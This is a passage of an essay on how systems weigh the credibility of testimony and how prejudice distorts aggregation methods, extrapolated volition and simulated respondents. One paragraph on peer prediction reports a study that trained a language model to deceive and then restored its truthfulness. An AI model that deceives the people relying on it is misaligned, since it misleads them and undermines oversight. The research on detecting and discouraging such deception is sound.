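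The results depended on the model and the task. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the probe scored a safe sequence of computer commands above a malicious one 87 percent of the time. With the 8-billion-parameter version, it did so 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the researchers used the probe to judge whether political statements were factually correct, its answers followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. The experiment tested the truth of statements, not the credibility of speakers, but it suggests that a standard that works on easy facts can end up measuring something else when the subject is political.

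### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction rewards people for answers that help to predict what others will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. To score one participant's answer, an independent judge estimates the probability of another participant's answer twice, before and after seeing the answer under assessment. The score is

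log P(other's answer | this answer) − log P(other's answer).

Suppose that yes and no are equally common in both worlds and the judge knows how often immigrants agree. An honest immigrant then scores an average of 0.066 per question in the second world but only 0.0008 in the first, where answers contain much less information. If the judge mistook the second world for the first, an honest immigrant there would score only 0.014, about a fifth of the proper score.

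If participants and judges share the same beliefs about how answers relate to one another, the method guarantees that no one can expect to gain by lying while everyone else is honest, and that no other stable arrangement rewards anyone more. Qiu, Carroll and Allen prove that this holds approximately when beliefs differ, as long as there are many participants and judges and their beliefs are drawn at random from the same distribution. In a large pool, participants no longer benefit from tailoring a lie to one judge.

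The theorem guarantees honesty, but an honest participant still reports their prejudices, and a larger sample of a prejudiced population contains the same prejudice. In the researchers' main training experiment, peer prediction restored most of the truthfulness that a model with 8 billion parameters had lost when it was trained to deceive, even though the judge was about sixty times smaller. This is good evidence that the method can discourage deliberate deception, but not that it can correct errors that everyone sincerely shares.

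The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. An answer earns

log(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. A second score rewards people for predicting accurately. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, turned the idea into a rule for choosing a group's answer, which is to select the one that is more popular than people predict.

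To see why this can work, suppose the residents of a town are asked whether waste has contaminated their wells. Everyone knows that if it has, 35 percent of residents will have noticed signs and say yes, and that if it hasn't, 10 percent will say yes by mistake. Everyone also starts out thinking contamination is 40 percent likely. A resident who has noticed something raises that estimate to 70 percent and predicts that 27.5 percent of residents will say yes, while one who has noticed nothing lowers it to 32.5 percent and predicts about 18 percent.

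| | Residents who say yes | Average prediction | Majority's answer | More popular than predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste has reached the wells | 35% | 21% | No | Yes |
| The wells are clean | 10% | 19% | No | No |

Every prediction lies between 10 and 35 percent, because each resident is unsure whether the wells are contaminated. The actual share of yes answers is 35 percent if they are and 10 percent if they aren't, so it exceeds the average prediction only when there is contamination. The rule is right in both cases, while majority voting always yields no. When there is contamination, the truth serum also gives the minority who noticed it a score of 0.51 and everyone else −0.19. A minority with real knowledge can therefore gain credibility by disagreeing with the majority.

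All this depends on people knowing how often each answer would come up in each case. *Collective Revelation* lists this as an assumption of such methods, along with people forming their beliefs independently. The analyst doesn't need to know these frequencies. *General identifiability of possible world models for crowd wisdom* (Prelec and McCoy, 2022) takes up the earlier paper's claim that an analyst can recover them from the answers and predictions of a large enough sample, if the respondents are ideal reasoners.

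Prejudiced people are not ideal reasoners about what others will say. Suppose the waste has reached the wells, but the people who noticed nothing think immigrants complain whatever the water is like, and so expect 45 percent of the town to say yes. This raises the average prediction to 39 percent, above the actual 35 percent, so the rule now selects "no". Prejudice against immigrants has changed the result by distorting predictions of their answers, even though nobody rated their credibility.

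Hidden prejudice is another danger. If 60 percent of people privately think immigrants exaggerate, but people expect only 40 percent to admit it, "immigrants exaggerate" becomes the surprisingly popular answer. The rule can't separate this kind of prejudice from knowledge that few people expect others to have.

*Surprising Popularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that nobody has to learn the true answer later, so the mechanism could even apply to moral questions such as abortion. Organizers could run such a survey, but the reasoning in the example requires respondents to know how opinion would differ depending on which answer is correct. Nobody knows what share of people would condemn abortion if it were wrong, or what share would if it were permissible. If upbringing determines moral opinion regardless of the truth, the shares would be the same in both cases, and no pattern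 of surprise could reveal which answer is correct.

The truth serum also works poorly with small groups, such as the few households near a plant. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that, with three respondents, honesty may not be anyone's best strategy, and an honest person may expect to lose by taking part. Scores can also fall without limit when someone predicts a share of exactly 0 or 100 percent, so programs have to cap the predictions.

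### Consistency and reflective equilibrium

People can also check whether their moral beliefs are consistent with each other. The philosopher John Rawls described a process of revising general principles and judgments about particular cases until they no longer conflict, and called the result reflective equilibrium. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues write in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) that people recognized the immorality of slavery because it was inconsistent with principles of innate human rights.

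However, consistency does not determine which belief to give up. A defender of slavery could remove the same conflict by denying that the principles applied to enslaved people. Suppose an official thinks that eyewitnesses are better sources than people who were absent, yet believes an engineer who has never visited the wells over the residents who drink from them. He could resolve the conflict by believing the residents, but he could also make an exception for residents who hope for compensation, and prejudice makes such exceptions seem natural.

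Qiu, Ismail and colleagues give a mathematical version of the idea for language models. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

log P(a₁) + log P(a₂ | a₁) + log P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …,

which is the log of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. A set is coherent if each answer is easy to predict from the others. The researchers found that searching for more coherent answers raised a small model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 25 to 36 percent, without anyone telling it which answers were right.

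The improvement comes from what the model already learned in training. The theory requires true answers to be more coherent, by the model's own measure, than the average set of answers it would produce. Otherwise, the search may settle on what the paper calls a "coherent-but-false equilibrium". A model whose training text repeatedly portrays immigrants' reports as unreliable could score the prejudiced set of answers as more coherent.

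One of their experiments illustrates how this might happen. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as one from someone who had just lost a job, and repeatedly regenerated each answer in light of the others. After about two thousand rounds, the model was answering scientific questions in the emotional style and calling photosynthesis a "sacred invitation". The researchers say they chose the setting that showed this most clearly. Still, a style that suited a quarter of the questions spread to the rest, though it was no better for explaining photosynthesis.

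### A coherence search that reduced bias

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a practical search of this kind called internal coherence maximization. It labels a collection of claims as true or false and tries to maximize

α × Σ log P(label | claim, all the other labels) − contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two parts and the last term counts pairs of labels that cannot both be right. The first part alone would reward labeling every claim "true", because each label would then be easy to predict. The search works as follows:

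1. Give a few claims, such as eight, random labels.
2. Pick another claim, or one that already has a label, and choose the label that the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. Resolve any contradictions that this creates.
4. Keep the change if the total improves. Occasionally keep it even if the total falls, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

On tests of common misconceptions and mathematical solutions, training on labels from this search worked as well as training on correct labels. But the search can find only ideas that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers secretly defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, the search did no better than chance.

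*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied the coherence search to moral judgments, including whether models recognize the same rights for everyone. The study combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities, such as "refugees", "women" and "wealthy people". Averaged over four openly downloadable models, the failure rates were 11.97 percent for models trained only to predict text, 9.85 percent for their chatbot versions and 4.1 percent with the coherence search.

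This substantial improvement came without anyone giving the models correct moral answers. But there are reasons to doubt that the search found and rejected prejudice. If it did, the result would be encouraging for anyone who hopes that a system can correct a learned prejudice from within.

The benchmark tests the same rights for every group, so the correct answer to each statement is the same for all 213 identities. Uniform labels are easy to predict, so the search could score well because it favors uniformity, without capturing anything about why people have equal rights. Testing this would require a second set of claims on which groups do differ, such as who may vote in national elections or who knows how many nurses work at night. If the search erased those differences too, its success on rights would be much less impressive.

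The wording also makes some failures ambiguous. Half of the design uses present-tense statements, such as the claim that people from North Korea "have the right to leave any country, including their own". A model that labels this false may be describing North Korean practice correctly. All the models made fewer errors when the statements described the rights people "should have". Some of the improvement on the present-tense statements may therefore come from models reading "have the right" more consistently as a moral claim.

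The benchmark doesn't measure credibility either. A juror could agree that Tom Robinson has the right to a fair trial and still disbelieve everything he says. To test credibility, Alizadeh and colleagues would have to give the search conflicting reports from different speakers and compare its labels with the facts.

In such a test, a coherent prejudice could score better than the truth. Suppose there are 100 reports, half of them from immigrants, and the model can tell from their content which are true with 80 percent confidence. Labeling the reports by their truth then scores about −22 on the first part of the formula. If the search instead labels every immigrant's report false and all the others true, the model can predict each label from the speaker's group with, say, 99 percent confidence, and the score rises to about −1. The rule against contradictions would help only where an immigrant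 and someone else had reported the same thing.

Some evidence suggests that searches behave this way. Wen and colleagues used theirs to infer whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, and it was right 80 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 60 percent for human annotators. The search can therefore find what a model has learned about differences between groups as readily as what it has learned about equal rights. Canavan and colleagues found that several methods that don't use correct answers, including one based on logical consistency, picked out whichever feature was most prominent. When they added a note that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points.

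Alizadeh and colleagues found the smallest improvements for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. Perhaps people who oppose equal rights in these areas more often base their opposition on a developed doctrine, which a search for coherence would be unlikely to filter out. The study did not test this explanation.

A designer could require identical reports to get the same label regardless of the speaker's name. This rule would block the prejudiced labels in the example, but it would bring back the assumption that the system is in the second world. It would also wrongly require the system to treat the nurse and the banker equally.

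### Combining standards that fail in different ways

None of these methods is neutral, but they don't all fail under the same conditions. Agreement and random checks, for example, give different patterns in the following situations:

| Situation | Immigrants agree with one another | Immigrants are right, by random checks | Credibility the system gives their factual reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability 0.6, judged correctly | 52% | 60% | 0.6 |
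| Reliability 0.6, judged correctly, with a shared newspaper | 68% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Reliability 0.8, prejudice on every topic | 68% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Reliability 0.8, prejudice on moral questions only | 68% | 80% | 0.8 |

Agreement alone can't distinguish the last three situations. In the second, random checks reveal that the agreement comes from the newspaper, not from superior knowledge. In the last, checks on facts find nothing wrong, but an identity-swap audit of moral comments would show that the system gives the same reasons less weight when an immigrant offers them. The audit couldn't establish how much weight the reasons deserve, but given its result and the immigrants' good factual record, the system's designers would have little justification for the difference.

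Agreement among methods, like agreement among witnesses, is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose three methods each identify the right world 75 percent of the time, both worlds were equally likely at the start, and all three methods point to the second. The odds that they are right are 27 to 1 if they err independently, but only 3 to 1, the same as for one method, if they always err together.

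A widely shared mistake could easily mislead most of these methods at once. Agreement, peer prediction and the truth serum all rely on what people say, and a coherence search relies on a model that learned from what people wrote. The result of a water test, however, doesn't depend on whom anyone believes. An agency can therefore use random checks such as water tests to find out how well the other methods work on topics with known answers before relying on those methods elsewhere.

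The evidence suggests that combining methods helps but is not dependable. Canavan and colleagues combined training on easy, checkable statements with a search for consistency in the harder ones, and also pooled many probes. Only some of the pooled probes rated political statements more by their accuracy than by their political leaning. But no combination worked reliably on all the tests. Every method that lacked correct answers for the hard material was also nearly as confident about moral and political claims as about mathematics. Outside an experiment, nobody would have the answers needed to notice such a failure.

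For factual reports, partial standards can achieve much of what a neutral one would if a random sample of the reports can be checked. For moral judgments, they can reveal unjustifiable differences in treatment, but the size of the correction still depends on an assumption about how far prejudice carries over from one subject to another.

A system doesn't always need to know how reliable a group is to settle a dispute. If five immigrants contradict an engineer who is right 80 percent of the time, the log-odds rule favors the immigrants whether they are right 60 or 80 percent of the time. If only two immigrants contradict the engineer, the rule gives the engineer's answer a probability of 64 percent under the first assumption and 20 percent under the second. An agency that can afford only one water test should therefore use it on the dispute with two immigrants. When a moral dispute depends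 on the same uncertainty and no test can resolve it, the agency can publish the result under each assumption and let the people who will have to defend the choice make it.

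## Credibility in a model of collective moral development

An agency that settles a dispute about wells has to judge what people tell it now. A system that extrapolates humanity's wishes also has to predict what people would think after years of learning and talking together, which depends on whom they would listen to. If the prediction starts from prejudiced credibility weights, those simulated years could reduce the prejudice or make it worse.

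### Who persuades whom

Yudkowsky wants the AI to model in detail each person's mind and how those minds would affect one another if people "had grown up farther together". He concedes that nobody could predict social interaction exactly, but thinks a single person's future wishes are just as hard to predict. The AI would therefore calculate a range of possible outcomes. Where the outcomes vary widely, which he calls spread, the AI would leave the question for people to decide.

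A model of collective moral development needs a rule for how much people persuade one another. Suppose the resident whose well water turned brown tells her simulated neighbors that it is unfair to build another plant beside them. The rule determines how much each neighbor changes their mind. A designer could copy the way people really respond to one another, but an accurate copy would reproduce their prejudices. If the real town would disbelieve her for twenty years, the simulated town would too. The designer could instead make listeners respond only to the quality of her evidence and reasons, but that requires a standard for how much her evidence and reasons should persuade people, which designers lack.

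Yudkowsky allows for the idealized rule. He writes that the extrapolation may treat some social influences as "not worth extrapolating", such as the appeal of trash-talk television. Prejudice is an obvious candidate for exclusion, and many people who have prejudices sincerely wish they didn't. But the decision to exclude an influence has to start from people's present judgments. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an invented virtue, being "flongy". People can't begin by asking what they would count as flongy if they were flongier. Similarly, a majority that considers its prejudiced views of immigrants realistic would not identify them as prejudice to be removed.

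He also dislikes the idea of giving more weight to the wishes of wiser and kinder people, because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". But equal weights in the final count don't correct misjudgments of credibility made earlier in the simulation.

The later summary on Arbital drops the social condition. It describes what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. A person extrapolated this way doesn't need to be persuaded by anyone else. But the system still has to decide what counts as an argument. If it has filed the resident's complaint under "concerns about property values", her extrapolated neighbors will not consider her argument, even though they are supposed to consider all of them.

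### How a deficit compounds

A small calculation shows how simulated discussion can affect a group that starts with too little credibility. Two groups hold opposed views, placed at 1 and 0 on a scale. The first group has a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3, so the consensus, which is the weighted average of their views, is 0.7. In each round, the model multiplies each group's weight by how close the group's view is to the consensus, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

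Closeness is one minus the distance from the consensus, which gives 0.7 for the first group and 0.3 for the second. The products are 0.49 and 0.09, and rescaling turns them into 0.84 and 0.16. The consensus has now moved toward the larger group, so the next round is harsher, and the smaller weight falls to 0.03. For a group with weight w, each round gives

w′ = w² / [w² + (1 − w)²].

This doubles the log odds of the group's weight every round, so even a slight deficit grows quickly. Suppose two groups deserve equal weight, but prejudice lowers one group's weight to 0.45. Over five rounds, that weight falls to 0.40, 0.31, 0.17, 0.04 and 0.002.

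The decline depends on treating closeness to the consensus as a sign of credibility, although the consensus depends on the weights. Methods that score speakers by agreement make the same assumption. If that assumption is dropped, a deficit can persist without growing. If everyone moved to the weighted average and the weights never changed, the town would settle at 0.7, and the smaller group would keep the influence it started with.

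Independent feedback can reverse the decline. Suppose that in each round both groups make predictions that somebody then checks, such as which wells will fail a water test. The model multiplies each group's weight by the share of its predictions that came true, with or without the factor for closeness:

| Rule for updating the weights | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the consensus only | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
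| Feedback only (smaller group right 80% of the time, larger group 40%) | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Closeness and the same feedback | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Closeness and stronger feedback (90% and 30%) | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.71 |

In the third row, the smaller group is right twice as often as the larger one and still loses. When both factors apply, the feedback has to favor the smaller group by more than the larger group's initial lead of seven to three. A group that starts far enough behind can therefore lose even when the evidence moderately favors it.

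Real discussion is more complicated than this calculation, because people change their minds as well as their opinions of one another, and some small minorities have persuaded almost everybody. The calculation still shows that a designer can't assume a small error in the starting weights is harmless without knowing how the simulation updates those weights.

### Before, during or after

A designer who knows about a prejudice could correct it before the extrapolation starts, while it runs, or once it has finished.

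Correcting the starting weights is the simplest option, but under the consensus rule the correction would have to be impossibly precise. If the disadvantaged group deserves a weight of 0.5 and the correction brings it only to 0.49, its weight falls to 0.22 after five rounds and below 0.01 after seven. Under a rule that relies on feedback, the same error would hardly matter.

An online post, *CEV*, recommends combining everyone's wishes first and then extrapolating the result, instead of the reverse, because people may agree less the further a system extrapolates. For example, a Marxist and a libertarian may treat their neighbors in much the same way, yet would design very different worlds if they had the power. Combining first would stop simulated discussion from shrinking a group's influence any further. But if credibility affects how the system combines the wishes, it would also lock in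 the group's influence at today's level, before anybody has learned anything in the group's favor.

Correction during the process can address the rule itself. A tester could run an identity-swap audit inside the simulation, giving the same argument to two simulated speakers from different groups and comparing how much the listeners change their views. The designer could then change the rule so that the speaker's group no longer makes a difference where it shouldn't. Yudkowsky would accept this only as part of the original design. He thinks programmers have a duty not to tinker with an extrapolation once it is running, because choosing its results for humanity would amount to taking over the world.

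Correcting the weights later repairs little of the damage. Once the smaller group's weight has fallen from 0.30 to 0.03, raising it to equality means multiplying its odds by about 30. This is easy if the system has kept a record of the group's views, but it cannot recover the replies, compromises and new questions that would have followed if others had taken the group seriously in the first round.

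Yudkowsky considers a final check in which a "Last Judge", chosen for broad-mindedness, would look at the predicted outcome and approve or stop it. The judge could block a disaster but couldn't restore a lost argument, and would bring present-day prejudices to the task. Yudkowsky himself imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He expects that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and that some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there.

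His idea of spread suggests a better safeguard. The AI could run the extrapolation several times with different credibility weights, say 0.3 and 0.5 for the disputed group. If the results differed, it would treat the question as unsettled and take no action on it. This works without knowing which weight is right, but it does require suspecting the right group. If nobody thought to vary the weight of a group subject to prejudice, every run would contain that prejudice and the results would agree because of it.

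### Whether better knowledge would remove prejudice

A defender of extrapolation can reply that these corrections are unnecessary, because people who knew more would be less prejudiced. Yudkowsky expects knowledge to bring people's wishes closer together, since many disagreements rest on different guesses about facts. The urn game provides evidence for this in a simple setting, where language models that discounted reporters described as Black stopped doing so once they had a record of which reports were true.

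Yudkowsky also addresses some prejudices that resist evidence because people have a motive for keeping them. In his example, Fred wants to kill Steve and sincerely says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that the hatred came first and the justification afterwards. Because Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, the AI predicts that he would be horrified by his plan if he felt less hatred, and it doesn't count the plan among his real wishes. The same reasoning could apply to a man who dismissed women's evidence to feel superior, provided that he would disown the motive if he recognized it.

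The reply to this defense is that prejudice helps determine which testimony becomes knowledge. Most complaints, unlike those in Flint, never attract investigators. An AI that learned every document in an agency's archive could "know more" than any resident, yet its only record of a resident's complaint might be the officials' dismissal of it.

Which side is right depends on how the AI gets its knowledge. Yudkowsky's AI might have a complete readout of each person's brain. It could then read the resident's memory of brown water even if nobody had ever believed her, and neighbors who shared its knowledge would accept that she saw it. Such an AI would hardly need testimony from living people about past events. But nobody knows how to build one, and a system that learns from text or interviews has only what people said and what others chose to record.

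Even with perfect access to memories, the neighbors could accept every fact about the wells and still give little thought to the resident's judgment that the plan is unfair. Knowing more facts would help only if they dismissed her because of a factual mistake.

### What abolition depended on

Yudkowsky gives the end of slavery as an example of moral growth that an AI should anticipate, so it is a useful test. Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) attributes both changes to persistent activists in Britain, who organized petitions and a boycott of slave-grown sugar, and to resistance by enslaved people across the Atlantic.

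Elizabeth Anderson thinks the resistance was essential to the moral argument as well as to the politics. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she discusses the eighteenth-century French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet. He argued that women should have equal rights at once, because denying them was a violation. He thought slavery violated people's rights too, but he proposed a gradual emancipation that would have kept most enslaved people in slavery for decades, partly to protect the slaveholders' fortunes. Anderson sees a bias in this difference. Condorcet was well informed, reasoned carefully and opposed slavery, so his views are close to what extrapolating from the educated opinion of his time might produce.

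Sympathetic writers could also lower the credibility of the people they defended. Jorati, in *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments*, describes many antislavery authors who argued that enslavement degrades the mind. To rebut the racist claim that Black people were naturally inferior, they blamed any difference on slavery. A reader who accepted this argument would have had a reason to oppose slavery but also a reason to doubt what enslaved people said about it. A system that learned from that debate could pick up this doubt from both sides.

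Some of the best evidence about slavery did not depend on anyone's credibility. Slaveholders wrote at length that enslaved people were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson replies that enslaved people continually escaped north, and no free workers went south asking to be enslaved. An observer who refused to believe anything enslaved people said could still have seen which way they traveled. This was the kind of independent feedback that reverses the compounding example. Enslaved people also broke tools, left plantations without passes and wrote accounts of their treatment. In Anderson's view, they declared through each act of resistance that they did not accept the system, and she thinks morality consists of rules that everyone could accept together.

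Anderson uses "contention" to mean pressure that less powerful people put on the powerful, and argues that the powerful seldom correct their own biases through discussion alone. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) extends the argument to the period after slavery. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with systems of free labor, and freed people's disputes over the terms were critical in shaping how their societies understood freedom. If she is right, a simulation that consists only of people exchanging arguments leaves out the process that produced much of the change. It would also have to model strikes, escapes and boycotts, and what people learned from them.

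Anderson is skeptical of simulated deliberation, by which she means philosophers imagining a case and consulting their intuitions. People often deliberate carefully about a real decision and then regret it once they live with the result. Deliberation about an imaginary case is less serious, so she trusts it even less. Her remarks concern thought experiments, not computers. A very good computer simulation might predict the regret, but it would have to predict how people react to arrangements that nobody has yet tried.

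This one history is limited evidence, because white abolitionists' arguments and petitions also mattered and it is hard to say how much each cause contributed. Animals and infants have gained legal protection without organizing resistance, so pressure from the victims can't be the only route to moral improvement. The historian Christopher Brown, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, argues that abolition was not inevitable. Many societies questioned slavery, but he finds only one lasting and successful movement against it, begun in eighteenth-century Britain. On that view, an accurate extrapolation from 1700 would have shown a wide spread of possible outcomes, and Yudkowsky's AI would not have acted against slavery.

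The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that moral inquiry should be a conversation that includes everyone a question affects, avoids factual mistakes, and has participants who try to find an outcome they can all live with. This rule would address part of Anderson's concern. Condorcet's plan would have fared badly in a conversation that included the people it kept in slavery. Animals and future generations would need someone to speak for them.

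Including people doesn't guarantee that others will believe them. The smaller group in the compounding example takes part in every round and still loses nearly all its influence. Kitcher's condition that participants care about finding something acceptable to all is therefore as important as who is included. Coherent extrapolated volition likewise counts every living person but doesn't ensure that the simulated people give one another a fair hearing.

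*Moral testimony and epistemic privilege* (Chamberlain, 2024) describes the philosopher David Borman's argument about what a fair hearing should involve. Borman thinks each person is best placed to understand their own experiences and interests. When someone whose life differs from ours says "that's demeaning to me", we should therefore accept it, because we often have no other way of learning this. A simulation could adopt this as a rule by giving extra credibility to what people say about how a policy affects them. It would still need some defense against false claims, and it would depend on the affected people speaking.

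### Testimony that nobody gave

In 2011 the philosopher Kristie Dotson described testimonial smothering, in which a speaker cuts short her own testimony because she expects her audience to be unwilling or unable to take it in properly. Dotson identifies three conditions: the testimony is risky to give, the audience shows that it wouldn't understand, and a harmful kind of ignorance explains why. To anyone reading the record, the speaker seems to have had nothing to say.

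*Testimonial smothering and domestic violence disclosure in clinical contexts* applies the idea to medicine. It tries to explain why patients with a history of domestic violence so often keep it from clinicians who might be able to help, and argues that these patients are vulnerable to smothering.

No credibility weight can recover testimony that people withhold. Suppose 20 of a clinic's 100 patients have experienced domestic violence and five say so. A system that gives all five full credibility will count five cases. Counting each of them four times would give the right total, but choosing that weight requires evidence from another source, such as an anonymous survey, that three in four stay silent. Even then, the result would represent the silent patients accurately only if their experiences resembled those of the five who spoke. That is unlikely if the patients in the most danger have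 the strongest reasons to say nothing.

People may stay silent even when they expect to be believed. *Testimonial Withdrawal and The Ontology of Testimonial Injustice* (McWilliams, 2024) examines injustices that arise from how dominant audiences react to testimony, beyond whether they hear, understand or believe it. For example, an immigrant might expect an agency to believe her complaint about a landlord but still not make it if she thinks the agency will pass her address to the police. An aggregation system could increase this kind of silence, for instance if residents learned that software had discarded earlier complaints like theirs.

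The remedies are practical ones, such as anonymity, protection from retaliation, interviewers people trust, and evidence that earlier testimony had an effect. All of them apply before the software receives any text.

### What simulated speakers leave out

A designer might use a language model to simulate what the missing people would have said. This would work only if the model's answers change in the right way when it is prompted to answer as a different person.

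In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) had Mistral-7B, a small open model, predict how Americans in particular groups had answered survey questions. Each group combined two characteristics, such as being Asian and Hindu, or under 30 and a Democrat. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's predictions by less than 2 percent of their error, so a prediction that was wrong by 10 points would typically shift by less than 0.2 points. The predictions also didn't reliably move toward the new group's real answers.

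The model contained more information about the groups than its answers reflected. Robbani found parts of the model where the distances between groups partly matched the differences in their real answers, with a correlation of up to 0.63, though the match was weak for combinations of race and religion. Predictions read directly from one of these parts were 21 to 31 percent closer to the survey than the model's own answers. But they captured almost nothing about how the groups ranked on any single question, so they can't replace asking the groups themselves.

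Other models respond much more to identity. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models fill in a workplace questionnaire using the profiles of real Lithuanian employees, then changed one characteristic at a time. Switching between a managerial and a non-managerial role moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the 0.46 difference among the real employees. Changing education moved them by 0.33, compared with 0.44 among the employees. Changing gender moved them by only 0.06, which appears right, because the human data did not support a gender difference.

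Simulated people therefore do take some account of who they are supposed to be, but they had subtler faults in this study. Each simulated respondent's answers varied less than a real person's, and the models often connected attitudes too neatly. In four of seven tests of whether one attitude influenced another through a third, the simulated data showed a significant effect where the employees' answers showed none. A simulation of moral development consists largely of such links between beliefs, so invented links could seriously distort the results over many rounds.

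Public comments are a harder test because they involve reasons as well as ratings. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, assembled 42.3 million comments sent to 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026. They asked five models how 558 proposed rules should change and compared the replies with the public's. For GPT-5 mini, the differences were large:

| Share of claims that | Human commenters | GPT-5 mini |
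|---|---|---|
| Draw on experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Make a normative argument | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Make a procedural argument | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Oppose the proposal | 30.4% | 5.1% |
| Recommend modifying it | 43.8% | 85.9% |

The near absence of personal experience from the model's comments is partly a good thing, because the model has no well to report on and inventing one would be worse. The figures become a problem if an agency treats such comments as a sample of what the public would say, or if an extrapolation uses them that way. The resident's report of her experience and her complaint about fairness are the two kinds of claim that almost disappear.

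Asking the models to play particular groups did not solve this. Spangher and colleagues gave them seven roles, including industry representatives and labor unions, but the roles changed the models' agreement with each real group by only a few percentage points. Most models agreed least with unions, whose positions were also unpopular with other human commenters, though less so. About three quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6 percent of the models'. OpenAI has since released stronger models than the ones in the study, and they may write better comments, but they would still have no way of knowing what color the water was in a particular kitchen.

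This limits what any credibility correction can achieve in a simulation. Fully believing a simulated immigrant adds little if her answer is nearly the same as everyone else's. If her answer comes from a stereotype, the correction introduces an error and attributes it to immigrants.

### Testing extrapolation on the past

ProgressGym, which Tianyi Qiu and colleagues released in 2024, lets researchers test some of these ideas on history. It contains nine centuries of text and 18 language models adapted to the writing of different periods. Its three tasks are to keep up with values as they change, to predict how they will change next, and to manage the feedback as people and AI systems influence each other's values. The second task is a small version of extrapolation, and researchers can check its predictions against text from later centuries.

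Researchers could use a collection of historical texts to study how much credibility a system gives different authors. They could have the system predict opinion about slavery in 1850 from texts written before 1800, once with and once without the writings of formerly enslaved people, such as Olaudah Equiano's 1789 autobiography. If adding these writings made no difference, the researchers could run an identity-swap audit by attributing the same passages to a white clergyman and checking whether the prediction changed.

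The results would need careful interpretation. ProgressGym's models started out as modern ones, so they may have learned about later moral views before they were trained on old texts. The written record of earlier centuries also comes mostly from educated people with access to printers, so accurately predicting later texts means predicting what those people would write. Later opinion isn't always better, either. A system that correctly forecast white Americans' views in 1900 from the texts of 1870 would have predicted broad support for segregation. Success would show that a system can predict changes in moral views, including changes produced by prejudice.

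### One volition or several

Some critics would rather not extrapolate a single volition for everyone. In the published questions and answers on Yudkowsky's proposal, one correspondent objects that the extrapolated majority could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky agrees that if 80 percent of humanity formed one bloc, it might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent, which he considers "a real possibility". He won't prohibit this in advance, because programmers who wrote in their own list of rights would be deciding for humanity, and he expects they would get some of those rights wrong.

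Giving extra influence to small groups with strong wishes offers some protection to a discredited minority, but it could also let a cruel minority control the future. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to one method of bargaining, in which each party's fallback is a random chance of becoming dictator. Suppose 1 percent of people truly want everyone else to suffer, and that this suffering would be 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. The 1 percent chance that one of them becomes dictator then cancels the whole value of the best outcome, so the others would concede almost anything to avoid that risk.

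A commenter on *CEV* suggests extrapolating each community separately. This would keep the town's opinion of immigrants out of the immigrants' own extrapolation, so their views would no longer lose influence with each round of discussion. Another participant worries that people might be unable to undo a built-in division into communities, even if they came to regret it. Yudkowsky objects similarly to extrapolating each individual separately, because a collective process could later choose to divide itself, but separate processes would have no way to merge.

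Separation also helps only people who live apart from those who discount them. Immigrants and native-born residents may drink from the same river, so their extrapolations would still have to match on what is in it. Women don't form a community separate from men, so any division by town, nation or religion would probably put Marge Sherwood and Herbert Greenleaf in the same group.
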